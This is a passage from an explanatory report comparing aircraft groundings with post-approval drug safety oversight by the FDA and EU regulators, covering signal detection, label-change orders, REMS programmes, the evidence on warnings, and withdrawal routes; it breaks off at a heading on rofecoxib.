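| Aircraft | Trigger | Duration | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | An engine came off during takeoff and the aircraft crashed; inspectors then found damage on others | About five weeks | Inspections and limits on how mechanics removed the engines |
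| 787, 2013 | Two battery failures in nine days, with no deaths | About three months | A redesigned battery system inside a vented steel enclosure |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | A crash with evidence linking it to an earlier one | 20 months | New software, wiring changes, sensor tests and pilot training |
| MD-11, 2025 | An engine came off during takeoff and the aircraft crashed | More than three months | Inspection and repair by a method the FAA approved |

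The length of a grounding depends largely on how much of the safety case has to change. The DC-10 could return quickly because the main cause was a maintenance shortcut that had cracked the structure holding the engine. Airlines could check for cracks and stop using the shortcut. The 787 needed new hardware, and Boeing had to reconsider an entire control system on the MAX.

The fix that ends a grounding may have been proposed before the grounding began. The Senate Commerce Committee reported an account that an FAA engineer had warned managers about a possible uncontrolled fire because the 787's battery had no fireproof enclosure. According to this account, the engineer had originally proposed the vented steel box that later allowed the aircraft to fly again.

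The MD-11, a cargo aircraft developed from the DC-10, had a similar history of early warnings. On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 lost its left engine and the structure attaching it to the wing while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three people on board and twelve on the ground, according to *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026). The FAA grounded the type four days later, long before investigators had finished, whereas it had grounded the MAX only after a second crash. A pilot might recover from a false sensor reading, but no emergency procedure could make it acceptable for an engine to fall off.

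Investigators traced the failure to a broken bearing in the engine mount. In 2011, Boeing had told operators about earlier failures of the same part, but it did not consider them a threat to safe flight. UPS never required the detailed inspections that could have revealed the problem (Associated Press, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, 2026). It blamed Boeing's guidance for that decision (Betz, *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*, 2026). Boeing's advice was voluntary, and the FAA had not issued a directive requiring the inspections.

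*MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026) indicates that FedEx had put its MD-11s back into service by June 2026. UPS retired its MD-11s. In December, FedEx ordered 16 Boeing cargo jets as it prepared to retire its MD-11s by 2032, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

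## How new drug harms are detected after approval

Drug harms are seldom as obvious as an engine falling off an aircraft, which led the FAA to ground the MD-11 four days after a single crash. A patient who has a heart attack while taking a new painkiller might have had it anyway, and the doctor may never suspect the drug. The FDA therefore looks for patterns across many patients, mostly in evidence that arrives after it has approved the drug. It is searching for signals, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a drug and a harm strongly enough to warrant investigation.

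### What approval trials miss

In their editorial *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety*, Mintzes and Fuller (2022) blame gaps in safety evidence on trials that expose too few people, end too soon and exclude vulnerable groups such as the elderly. Yale researchers found that most pivotal trials, the main trials supporting an approval, had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to KQED.

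The rule of three estimates how common a reaction could be even if a trial has no cases of it. If none of n patients has the reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If a reaction affects 1 in 1,000 patients, the chance that a trial of 3,000 patients has no cases is about 5% (0.999^3,000). A trial with no cases among 3,000 patients therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If two million people later took the drug, 2,000 of them could have the reaction.

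The rule works for reactions that hardly ever happen without the drug. It is harder to detect that a drug makes a common illness more frequent. Suppose 1 in 100 patients would have a heart attack during the trial without the drug, and the drug raises that risk by a fifth. With 3,000 patients on the drug and 3,000 on a placebo, the researchers would expect 36 heart attacks in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily produce. But among a million similar patients, the drug would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks.

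A six-month trial cannot detect a harm that takes two years to develop, however many patients it enrolls. It also reveals little about patients with failing kidneys if the company excluded them. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* points out that the FDA's faster approval routes often accept fewer and shorter trials. Patients may get a useful drug sooner, but more of the evidence about its safety has to come from people who take it after approval.

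### Reports from companies, doctors and patients

The oldest source of evidence is individual reports of patients' bad reactions. Drug companies must pass on the reports they receive, while doctors, patients and relatives can report voluntarily, according to FDA's *Drug Safety Priorities Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). A company has 15 calendar days to report a serious reaction that isn't listed on the drug's label, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has 24 hours to report a dangerous defect.

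For years these reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which held more than 17 million of them by mid-2022, according to *Anti-TNF-α therapy induced psoriasis in rheumatoid arthritis patients*, a study that used the database. In March 2026 the FDA moved the data to a new Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also covers vaccines, medical devices and other products. The FDA says its old infrastructure often made the reports less useful. The main difficulty remains that someone has to suspect the drug and take the trouble to report it.

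Reports work best when the cause is obvious to the person reporting, as with a wrong dose, because no statistical test is needed to connect the error with the drug. The FDA receives more than 100,000 reports of medication errors a year. Some showed that patients were getting the wrong dose of nirsevimab, a drug against a respiratory virus, so the agency began examining the relevant reports every week or month.

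### The proportional reporting ratio

Most suspected reactions are less clear, and the FDA receives far too many reports to investigate each one from scratch. Statistical screening helps reviewers decide where to look. One of the simplest measures, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the same share for other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis developed it with British data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001).

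The figures in this example are invented:

| | Liver-failure reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 400,000 | 0.005 |

PRR = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4

Liver failure's share of reports is therefore four times as large for the new drug as for other drugs. Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4 for a signal. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance, and a threshold of 4 is slightly stricter than the usual 5% significance level. The invented drug passes easily, with a chi-squared value of about 45. A drug with only three liver-failure reports among 100 would also pass.

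Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 new drugs with many reports and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, and 13% were probably effects of the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. This is a respectable result for a screening tool, but a signal is not necessarily a newly discovered harm. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a recent analysis of Japanese reports, uses the same thresholds but corrects for testing many combinations of drug and reaction, since some will look unusual by chance.

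The database doesn't record how many people took the new drug, so a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 4 does not mean that patients on it are four times as likely to have liver failure. Twenty cases would be 1 in 1,000 if 20,000 people took the drug, but 1 in 100,000 if two million did. Counts of AI incidents have the same limitation unless someone also knows how much people use each model.

Doctors also fail to report many reactions. This would not change the PRR if they missed the same proportion of every kind, but they are more likely to report liver failure than a headache, and more likely to report either if the drug is new. Publicity can distort the ratio further. Suppose a news story prompts doctors to report 20 old, unreported cases of liver failure among the new drug's users. Liver failure then accounts for 40 of the drug's 1,020 reports, and the PRR rises to nearly 8, although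 the drug has not become more dangerous.

A low ratio is poor evidence that a drug is safe, because the ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to the liver. If the drug caused a harmless rash and doctors sent in 1,000 reports of it, liver failure's share of the drug's reports would halve and the PRR would drop to 2, barely enough to count as a signal.

### Searching health records

Health records can supply the missing count of users. The FDA's Sentinel System draws on the electronic records of insurers and health-care organisations, and the Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) calls it one of the world's largest databases of its kind. The organisations keep their own data, run programs that the FDA sends them, and return summarised results. A program might count liver failures among people who started the new drug and among similar people who started an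 older one, whether or not anyone suspected the drug in each case.

The comparison is still imperfect, because doctors may give the new drug to sicker patients. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking whether each person had the reaction more often while taking the drug than at other times. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators for Drug Safety* tested a version of this method on British medical records. Five of the 14 signals it found in records from 1997 and 1998 were not yet on the drugs' labels. But it missed the link between the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and inflamed tendons, which individual reports had already revealed and which was already on the label. It found that link only in records from 2017 and 2018.

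### Required studies and scheduled reports

If the FDA has a specific worry about a drug when it approves it, it can require the company to investigate afterwards by running another trial, following patients through a registry or using health records. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 widened this power. Of 110 new drugs approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 came with at least one required study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Belgium's nuclear regulator similarly let the Doel 3 reactor restart on condition that Electrabel test irradiated steel afterwards. In both cases the public is exposed to a possible harm while the company investigates it, so a late study prolongs the exposure.

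The 2007 act also required the FDA to analyse the reports on each drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. Eglovitch (2024), in *FDA finalizes best practices guide for postmarketing safety studies*, reports that a guide for FDA staff has replaced this requirement. Under the guide's risk-based approach, staff can concentrate on the drugs that worry them most. That is probably a better use of their time, though a fixed review had the advantage of including drugs that had raised no concern.

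In the European Union, companies normally submit a periodic safety update report every six months for a new drug's first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. Regulators can set a different interval for a particular substance. In each report, the company must weigh all the evidence on the drug's benefits and risks up to a cut-off date, including evidence from before the latest reporting period. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee can then recommend keeping the approval as it is, changing it, suspending it or revoking it.

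These reports are the nearest equivalent in medicine to a nuclear plant's periodic safety review, and here too the company writes the first assessment of its own product. But they are due much more often, and most often when the drug is new and regulators know least about it.

### How the FDA assesses a signal

Once a signal appears, FDA specialists examine the individual reports together with trials, other studies and published research. They try to establish whether the drug caused the harm, for example by checking whether the reaction began after the patient started the drug and whether the patient's illness could explain it. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guide for companies, gives the legal definition of "new safety information", which covers a serious risk the FDA has learned of since approval, even if the knowledge comes only from "a new analysis of existing information".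 The FDA can therefore reopen its judgement without new cases if someone finds a danger in the original trial data. It can then change the label, restrict how doctors use the drug or, rarely, ask the company to withdraw it.

The FDA publishes a list of potential signals every quarter, and how long it takes to deal with them varies widely. One entry from the last quarter of 2023 concerned injectable heart drugs whose containers looked so alike that staff could pick up the wrong one. By July 2024, some of them had new labels. Another entry from that quarter concerned a possible link between acetaminophen (paracetamol) and a build-up of acid in the blood. In March 2026, the FDA was still considering whether to act on it. The law sets no strict deadline (Fronteras Desk, *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*).

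Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed up 603 signals that the FDA had published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those had led to action, nearly always a label change. The high share suggests that the FDA had discarded many weak signals before publishing the rest.

For safety signals from 2014 and 2015, Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for published studies, excluding case reports, that statistically confirmed the link between drug and harm. Of the 57 resolved signals with any relevant research, only 17 had such support for the FDA's action. Sentinel assessments supported none of the actions, but only four signals had a relevant assessment, so this is weak evidence against Sentinel.

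The FDA may well have had good reasons. It can see full case reports and confidential trial data, and a very rare reaction may never produce enough cases for a formal study. But in *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* (Schneider, 2022), Joseph Ross, the study's senior author, said the agency had documented no other evidence. If so, outsiders cannot easily check a decision or tell what new finding should reverse it. This also applies to decisions not to act, and Mintzes and Fuller want the FDA to publish the evidence for both kinds of decision.

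### How often problems emerge, and how late

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, provide the best-known measure of how often approved drugs turn out to have important new risks. They followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Seventy-one of them, or 32%, had at least one later safety event, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years. There were 123 events in total:

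| Safety event | Number |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 3 |
| New boxed warning (the most prominent warning on a US drug label) | 61 |
| FDA safety communication | 59 |

Only three of these drugs left the market for safety reasons, so it would be wrong to conclude that the FDA should have rejected a third of them. The one-third figure also does not measure how many harms went unnoticed. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the study could not establish whether the FDA was finding the right number of problems, although the agency might be able to find them sooner.

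Events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence of benefit, and nearly twice as frequent among drugs approved close to the agency's deadline. Deadline pressure may have led reviewers to miss problems, but difficult applications also take longer to review, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

The share of drugs with safety actions after approval depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found such actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%). Most were additions to the ordinary warnings section of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Only six of the drugs received new boxed warnings.

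*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the 2007 act made the FDA faster. Across 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, it found no statistically significant change in the time to the first safety action. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, however, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. One possible reason is that the act set timelines for negotiating label changes and let the FDA order a change if the company refused, as AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports. The study was not designed to prove the cause.

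Doernberg and colleagues also found that the first action took much longer for drugs for rare diseases. Such drugs may have few users, so a dangerous reaction can take years to appear even once. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a drug that a few hundred people take than for one that millions take.

Detecting a harm accounts for only part of the delay before a drug is withdrawn. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* examined drugs that companies or regulators around the world had withdrawn. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first published report of a harmful reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal. Some of the time between report and withdrawal is reasonable, because a first report may describe a single patient and prove very little.

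Warnings can follow the first published report of a harm much faster. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* covered a small group of especially severe reactions, which researchers first described in print a median of 7.5 years after approval. Of 13 resulting warnings, six came in the same year as the first published report and four in the year after. For these drugs, most of the delay came before the first report.

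## Drug safety tools short of withdrawal

When the FDA concludes that an approved drug causes serious harm, it usually leaves the drug on sale and warns doctors, requires more research or restricts who gets it. Most of these measures bind only the drug company, so a doctor can generally still prescribe a drug against the advice on its label. An airline, by contrast, breaks the law if it ignores an airworthiness directive.

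### What the FDA could not order before 2007

Until 2007, the FDA could ask a company to add a warning to a drug's label but had no express power to order one. Most companies agreed to negotiate the wording, but the FDA wrote in 2013 guidance that these negotiations were "often protracted" and that it had few ways to end them.

If a company refused to add a warning to a drug's label, the FDA had three options. It could start proceedings to withdraw the drug, which would also take it away from patients who benefited. It could publicise the risk itself and leave the label as it was. Or it could argue that the missing warning made the drug "misbranded", meaning illegally labelled, and take enforcement action. Withdrawal was the most severe threat but not a very credible one, because a company could reasonably guess that the FDA would not withdraw a useful drug over a paragraph of text.

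The FDA also had little power to require new studies of a drug already on sale, except in special cases such as accelerated approval. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA lacked a clear and effective process for making safety decisions about marketed drugs. The 2007 amendments let the agency order label changes and studies, and created the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a programme of conditions on a drug's use that go beyond its label.

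### From public warnings to restricted use

The FDA decides on all of the following measures, which run from the mildest to the strictest:

| Measure | Evidence needed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety communication | A concern that the FDA thinks people should know about, even if it is still investigating | None; doctors and patients decide what to do |
| Label change | New information about a serious risk | The FDA can order the change, and the company cannot legally ship the drug if it disobeys |
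| Boxed warning | The same, usually for a risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Required study or trial | A known serious risk, a signal of one, or data suggesting that one may exist | The company must keep to a timetable, with the same ban on shipping |
| REMS with a medication guide | New safety information, and a finding that the drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks without the programme | The company cannot legally ship the drug unless it complies |
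| REMS with restrictions on use | A specific serious risk that would otherwise lead the FDA to withdraw the drug | The same, and pharmacies may have to refuse the drug to patients who do not meet the conditions |

Under the U.S. Code (2020), only officials senior enough to approve a drug, such as division directors, can require a label change, a study or a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). This rule prevents a single reviewer from changing a drug's status, but it can leave the decision with the division that approved the drug. Under FDA's staff manual *Safety Labeling Changes Under Section 505(o)(4) of the FD&C Act* (2019), a team from several disciplines first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which offers some protection against this.

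The FDA orders boxed and ordinary warnings under the same power. The law does not require stronger proof for a boxed warning, even though it looks much more serious. The FDA has to judge how prominent the warning should be.

The FDA can require research on a drug already on sale only if it has new safety information. It can order a study only if the reports it receives and its own searches of health records would be insufficient. It can order a clinical trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments, only if a study would be insufficient. The company proposes a timetable and reports on its progress. If it falls behind without a reason the FDA accepts as good cause, it violates the law.

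The simplest form of REMS may consist of little more than a medication guide, a leaflet in plain language that patients receive with the drug, and a schedule for checking whether the programme works. The strictest can control each step between the company and the patient. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* allows the FDA to require that:

- doctors have special training or certification before they prescribe the drug;
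- pharmacies have certification before they dispense it;
- patients receive it only in certain places, such as hospitals;
- pharmacies see evidence of safe use, such as a laboratory result, before they dispense it;
- doctors monitor each patient;
- each patient joins a registry.

The FDA does not license doctors or pharmacists, so it controls them indirectly, through the drug company. The law lets the company monitor how well doctors and pharmacists carry out the main restrictions and take steps to improve their compliance. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and must not unduly burden access to the drug, particularly for patients who are seriously ill or live far from medical care.

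A REMS can take about ten months to set up. After the FDA tells a company that its drug needs one, the company normally has 120 days to propose a programme, and the FDA then has 180 days to act on it. The FDA can shorten the company's deadline to protect public health. The company can dispute the details before a board of federal scientists and health workers, but it cannot use that procedure to challenge the decision that the drug needs a REMS.

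### How the FDA orders a label change

Section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets deadlines for the label negotiations that used to drag on. The process starts when the FDA learns of new information that it determines should be on the label. New safety information can come from a trial, a report of a bad reaction, published research, health records or other scientific data the FDA considers appropriate. It must concern a serious risk, or how well an existing REMS is working. A risk is serious if it involves, for example, death, a stay in hospital, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. The FDA interprets the definition broadly in its September 2025 draft guidance, and the law sets no statistical threshold.

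Suppose the FDA decides that a drug's label should warn of liver failure. It sends the company a letter that identifies the source of the information, briefly describes the risk and proposes new wording. The deadlines are in calendar days:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The company proposes a label change or explains why none is needed | 30 days from the letter | 30 |
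| The FDA and the company discuss any disagreement | 30 days from the company's response, unless the FDA extends it | 60 |
| The FDA issues an order if they cannot agree | 15 days from the end of the discussions | 75 |
| The company submits the ordered wording | 15 days from the order | 90 |

After receiving the order, the company has five days to appeal within the FDA. If the appeal fails, it has 15 days to submit the new wording. If a company ignores the original letter, there is no discussion period and the FDA can issue an order after 30 days. The FDA can also shorten any of these periods if the new wording is necessary to protect public health.

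A dispute can still last well beyond 90 days, because the FDA can extend the discussions, though under the staff manual an extension should generally not exceed 30 days. The timetable also begins only after the FDA has reached a decision, so it does not speed up the investigation of a signal.

A company that defies an order cannot legally ship the drug between states and faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation, capped at $1 million per proceeding. The fines are small compared with the revenue from a successful drug, so the shipping ban is the more serious penalty. The ban is also a more credible threat than the old one of withdrawal, because the company can end it by changing a label.

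The FDA expects to issue such orders rarely. That may mean the power works, since a company that expects to lose has little reason to refuse. The rarity of orders also limits what outsiders can learn, because the FDA publishes every order but treats a letter about a single drug as confidential. If the company agrees to the change, the public sees the new label and the approval letter but not the letter that started the process.

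Yale researchers asked the FDA to publish these letters, with commercial secrets removed, along with a summary of its assessment (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Safety label guidance*). PhRMA, the main US drug industry group, wanted the FDA to announce nothing until the process was over, because an early announcement could damage a drug's reputation even if the FDA later dropped the proposal. That concern is fair while a letter is still in dispute, but it does not justify keeping the reasons secret once the label has changed.

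Under the draft, when drugs from several companies share a risk, the FDA also sends all the letters on the same day, sets a common end date for the discussions and tries to agree on one wording. If one company does not agree, the FDA can order it to comply without delaying the others. PhRMA objected that a company could end up with wording that its competitors had drafted. It also argued that a company that disputed the change and lost would have less time to prepare a new label.

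PhRMA's strongest objection is that the draft could let the FDA remove one of a drug's approved uses, because it lets the agency require changes in "any section" of the information for doctors. PhRMA argues that removing a use this way would partly withdraw the drug without the separate procedure that Congress created for withdrawals. It points out that Congress considered a bill to give the FDA this power and rejected it. The FDA could avoid the problem by stating that section 505(o)(4) does not extend to removing a use.

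### When a drug works less well than expected

In a 2018 law on opioid addiction, Congress added "information related to reduced effectiveness" to the grounds for a label change. A drug that stops working can be as dangerous as one with a toxic side effect. One of the FDA's examples is a drug that prevents heart attacks but reaches the bloodstream in smaller amounts if the patient takes a second medicine. Another is a cancer drug that helped patients on average in its trials but may not work for a subgroup with a life-threatening cancer.

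Under the draft guidance, the FDA generally intends to require a change only if the loss of effectiveness creates a serious risk. A headache pill that turns out to work slightly less well would not normally qualify.

A petition from June 2026 tests where that limit lies. Marc Matrana, a cancer doctor in New Orleans, asked the FDA to change the labels of six immunotherapy drugs for lung cancer, FDA Law Blog reports. He wants the labels to advise against using these drugs as the first treatment for patients whose tumours have certain changes in the ROS1 or RET genes, because drugs aimed at those changes work better. His evidence includes revised treatment guidelines, which he treats as a synthesis of newly available research. If the FDA agreed, companies might have to update a drug's label because better treatments had appeared, even if the drug itself had not changed. The guidance that would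 explain the FDA's approach was still a draft in June 2026.

### European counterparts

The European Union has similar measures but starts planning them earlier. Every company that applies to sell a new medicine must submit a risk management plan, whereas the FDA requires a REMS only for some drugs. Regulators can have the company write to doctors, change the product information or carry out a safety study. They can also require stronger measures, such as a programme to prevent pregnancy among women taking a drug that causes birth defects. A black triangle in the product information marks medicines under additional monitoring. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommends measures for the whole EU, and national authorities adapt the details to their own health systems.

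### Effects on prescribing and monitoring

A new label can meet legal requirements without changing how doctors use the drug. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, especially in patients who took certain other medicines or had certain illnesses. In June 1998 the FDA declared the drug contraindicated for these patients, meaning they should not take it, and strengthened the boxed warning. The manufacturer also wrote to doctors.

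Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, compared patients at three sites in the year before and the year after the warning. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% at the first site, from 30% to 28% at the second and from 60% to 58% at the third. The warning failed to stop the dangerous use, and a comparison over time cannot prove that it caused even this small fall.

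Doctors not knowing what their colleagues had prescribed can explain only part of the problem. *Drug utilization of cisapride and contraindicated drugs*, by Guo, Jones and colleagues, used insurance records for 38,757 patients from 1993 to 1998. One of the researchers worked for the manufacturer. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, reports that 4,414 of 131,485 cisapride prescriptions (3.4%) overlapped with a drug that the label warned against. The same doctor had prescribed both drugs in half of these cases. The percentage is much lower than at Smalley's three sites partly because it counts prescriptions instead of patients and leaves out illnesses that made cisapride dangerous.

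In early 2000 the FDA went further and advised doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort, and only after a heart tracing (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). The manufacturer ended ordinary US sales later that year.

Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, could cause liver failure, so the FDA recommended regular blood tests to monitor patients' livers and strengthened this advice in four steps. Researchers found that the share of patients tested before starting treatment rose from 15% to 44.6%, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. After the fourth step, 33.4% had a follow-up test at one month, but only 13% had one at five months. Fewer than 5% of patients received all the recommended tests.

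Doctors had evidently noticed the warnings, since liver testing before treatment had roughly tripled, but they were much less likely to repeat the tests every month. The FDA was relying on those repeat tests to catch liver damage early enough to make troglitazone's risks acceptable. The drug left the US market three years after its launch, by which time doctors had reported 90 cases of liver failure. The FAA relied on pilots in a similar way after the Lion Air crash, when they had to carry out a procedure correctly while Boeing prepared a fix.

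Results at one veterans' hospital suggest that monitoring could have been better. Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy (2003), in *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol*, found that only 6% of the hospital's troglitazone patients had full monitoring, compared with 54% of patients on rosiglitazone, a related drug. Rosiglitazone's label called for less frequent tests, which were probably easier to keep up. A regulator might therefore protect patients better by requiring fewer tests than by requiring a schedule that almost nobody completes.

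### The disputed antidepressant warning

A warning can also have too much effect, or the wrong kind. In 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning that antidepressants increased the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients under 18, and in 2007 it extended the warning to patients under 25. The first warning was based on short-term trials in children and adolescents, in which the risk was 1.95 times as high with an antidepressant as with a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), according to *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*. About 4% of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, and no patients in the trials killed themselves.

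The FDA wanted doctors to keep treating depression but to watch young patients closely, especially at the start of treatment. Critics argue that its warning discouraged doctors from treating depression anyway, and that untreated depression then led to more suicides. *The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* describes two patients with major depression who refused antidepressants and may have been at greater risk of suicide as a result. These cases illustrate the danger but don't establish how common it is.

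The larger studies are hard to interpret too. A well-known study by Gibbons and colleagues linked a 22% fall in prescriptions to a rise in youth suicide. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* rejects that link and quotes a criticism that such studies use poor methods or selected data. A basic weakness of these studies is that they compare trends in whole populations, so they cannot show whether the young people who died had gone without antidepressants because of the warning.

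In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans and colleagues defend the warning. They cite research in which doctors became more cautious about antidepressants and more likely to offer psychotherapy, though antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. Another study they discuss found that prescriptions for depressed young people were 10% below the expected trend by June 2007. A commentary on *Duty to Warn* agrees that doctors must be warned, but cites studies that found more suicides and suicide attempts, greater use of other psychiatric drugs and no significant change in psychotherapy.

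There is fairly good evidence that prescribing fell for a time, but the effect on suicide remains unsettled. Prescription counts also do not measure whether doctors monitored their patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warning. The warning may have affected other patients too. *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, a study of a similar warning in Japan, notes that earlier research found changes in prescribing for groups the warnings did not target.

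### Evidence on REMS

A restricted programme should work better than a warning because a pharmacy can refuse to dispense the drug if a required test is missing, but the evidence that REMS programmes achieve their goals is weaker than this suggests. In 2013 the US health department's Inspector General reviewed 49 programmes and found that the FDA considered only seven to be meeting all their goals. Nearly half of the companies' assessments lacked information that the FDA had requested, so it often could not tell whether the other programmes were working.

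The law requires companies to assess a REMS by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year after it is approved. Each assessment must address whether the programme is meeting its goals. But the company writes the assessment, and there may be no comparable group of patients outside the programme. If every patient has to join, researchers can compare them only with earlier patients or with people in other countries.

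### How warnings and restrictions end

The FDA can also find that it has been too cautious. Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, went on sale in the United States in 2006. Reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour followed, and in 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning and a clinical trial. The reports were hard to interpret because quitting smoking can itself affect mood.

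The trial, known as EAGLES, randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, another anti-smoking drug called bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half of them had a history of psychiatric illness. The researchers counted moderate and severe psychiatric events:

| Smokers | Varenicline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Psychiatric history | 6.5% | 4.9% |

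Chance could explain the higher rate among varenicline users with a psychiatric history. In December 2016 the FDA removed the drug's boxed warning and ended the REMS that had required a medication guide, but it kept the guide and an ordinary warning on the label.

The trial did not rule out such harm from varenicline. None of the roughly 2,000 people who took it killed themselves, but by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 670. The FDA had to weigh that uncertainty against the known danger of smoking and the chance that the warning was deterring people from an effective treatment. It took seven years to get the evidence to do so. A regulator that imposes a warning on weak evidence should therefore order a study that could justify removing it at the same time, as the FDA did here.

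Clozapine's restrictions lasted much longer. Doctors use this antipsychotic mainly for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. It can cause severe neutropenia, a loss of white blood cells that leaves the patient vulnerable to infection. American patients had needed regular blood tests to get clozapine since its approval in 1989. In 2015 the FDA combined the manufacturers' separate registries into one REMS, which required doctors and pharmacies to be certified and doctors to submit test results.

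The debate over clozapine's safety programme (REMS) was about whether it still justified the burden on patients and doctors, since the drug's risk of neutropenia was already accepted. A missing form could interrupt treatment, and some doctors avoided the drug because of the paperwork. In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the requirement to document test results was no longer necessary for safe use. In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting doctors and pharmacies to take part, and in June it formally ended the programme.

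The law lets a company propose removing any part of a REMS at any time, and lets the FDA require changes to reduce the burden on the health-care system. Clozapine's label still has a boxed warning about neutropenia and recommends the blood tests. But pharmacies no longer need to see a result before they dispense the drug, so patients now depend on their doctors to order the tests, as patients on troglitazone did.

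## Suspension, withdrawal and return of drugs

If no warning or restriction can make a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, the drug has to leave the market. Companies usually withdraw such drugs themselves, sometimes because the FDA has made clear that it will otherwise try to force them to. The formal procedure for forcing a withdrawal is slow, and patients can generally keep taking the drug until the procedure ends.

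### Legal routes off the market

Under the regulations in eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA can tell a company that a problem is serious enough for its drug to come off the market, and ask it to give up its right to a hearing. If the company agrees, the FDA withdraws the approval and publishes a brief summary of both sides' reasons. If it refuses, the FDA has to choose a harder route:

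| Route | Grounds | Is the drug on sale in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary withdrawal | The company agrees to remove the drug | Until the company stops selling it |
| Formal withdrawal after notice and the offer of a hearing | The drug is unsafe, or the evidence no longer shows that it is safe or that it works, or the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact | Yes, until the final decision |
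| Immediate suspension | An imminent hazard to public health | No; the hearing comes afterwards |
| Expedited withdrawal | The drug has accelerated approval and, for example, its confirmatory study failed | Yes, until the final decision |

Immediate suspension is the nearest equivalent to grounding an aircraft. The FDA cannot order it, because the statute gives that power only to the health secretary, who may not delegate it (Social Security Administration, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938). Joseph Califano used it as health secretary in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. A separate rule in the eCFR extends a suspension to any generic copies of the drug.

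European regulators can suspend a drug more readily. A suspension leaves the drug's marketing authorisation in place, so the company can get the suspension lifted by meeting set conditions, whereas revocation ends the authorisation. The EU's medicines directive allows revocation when a drug's benefits no longer outweigh its risks (Geddes 2026, *Tavneos*). If a danger is urgent, a national regulator can suspend a drug in its own country while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews it for the whole EU. For drugs with an EU-wide authorisation, the EMA makes a recommendation and the European Commission takes the binding decision.

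### Rofecoxib and the cost of waiting

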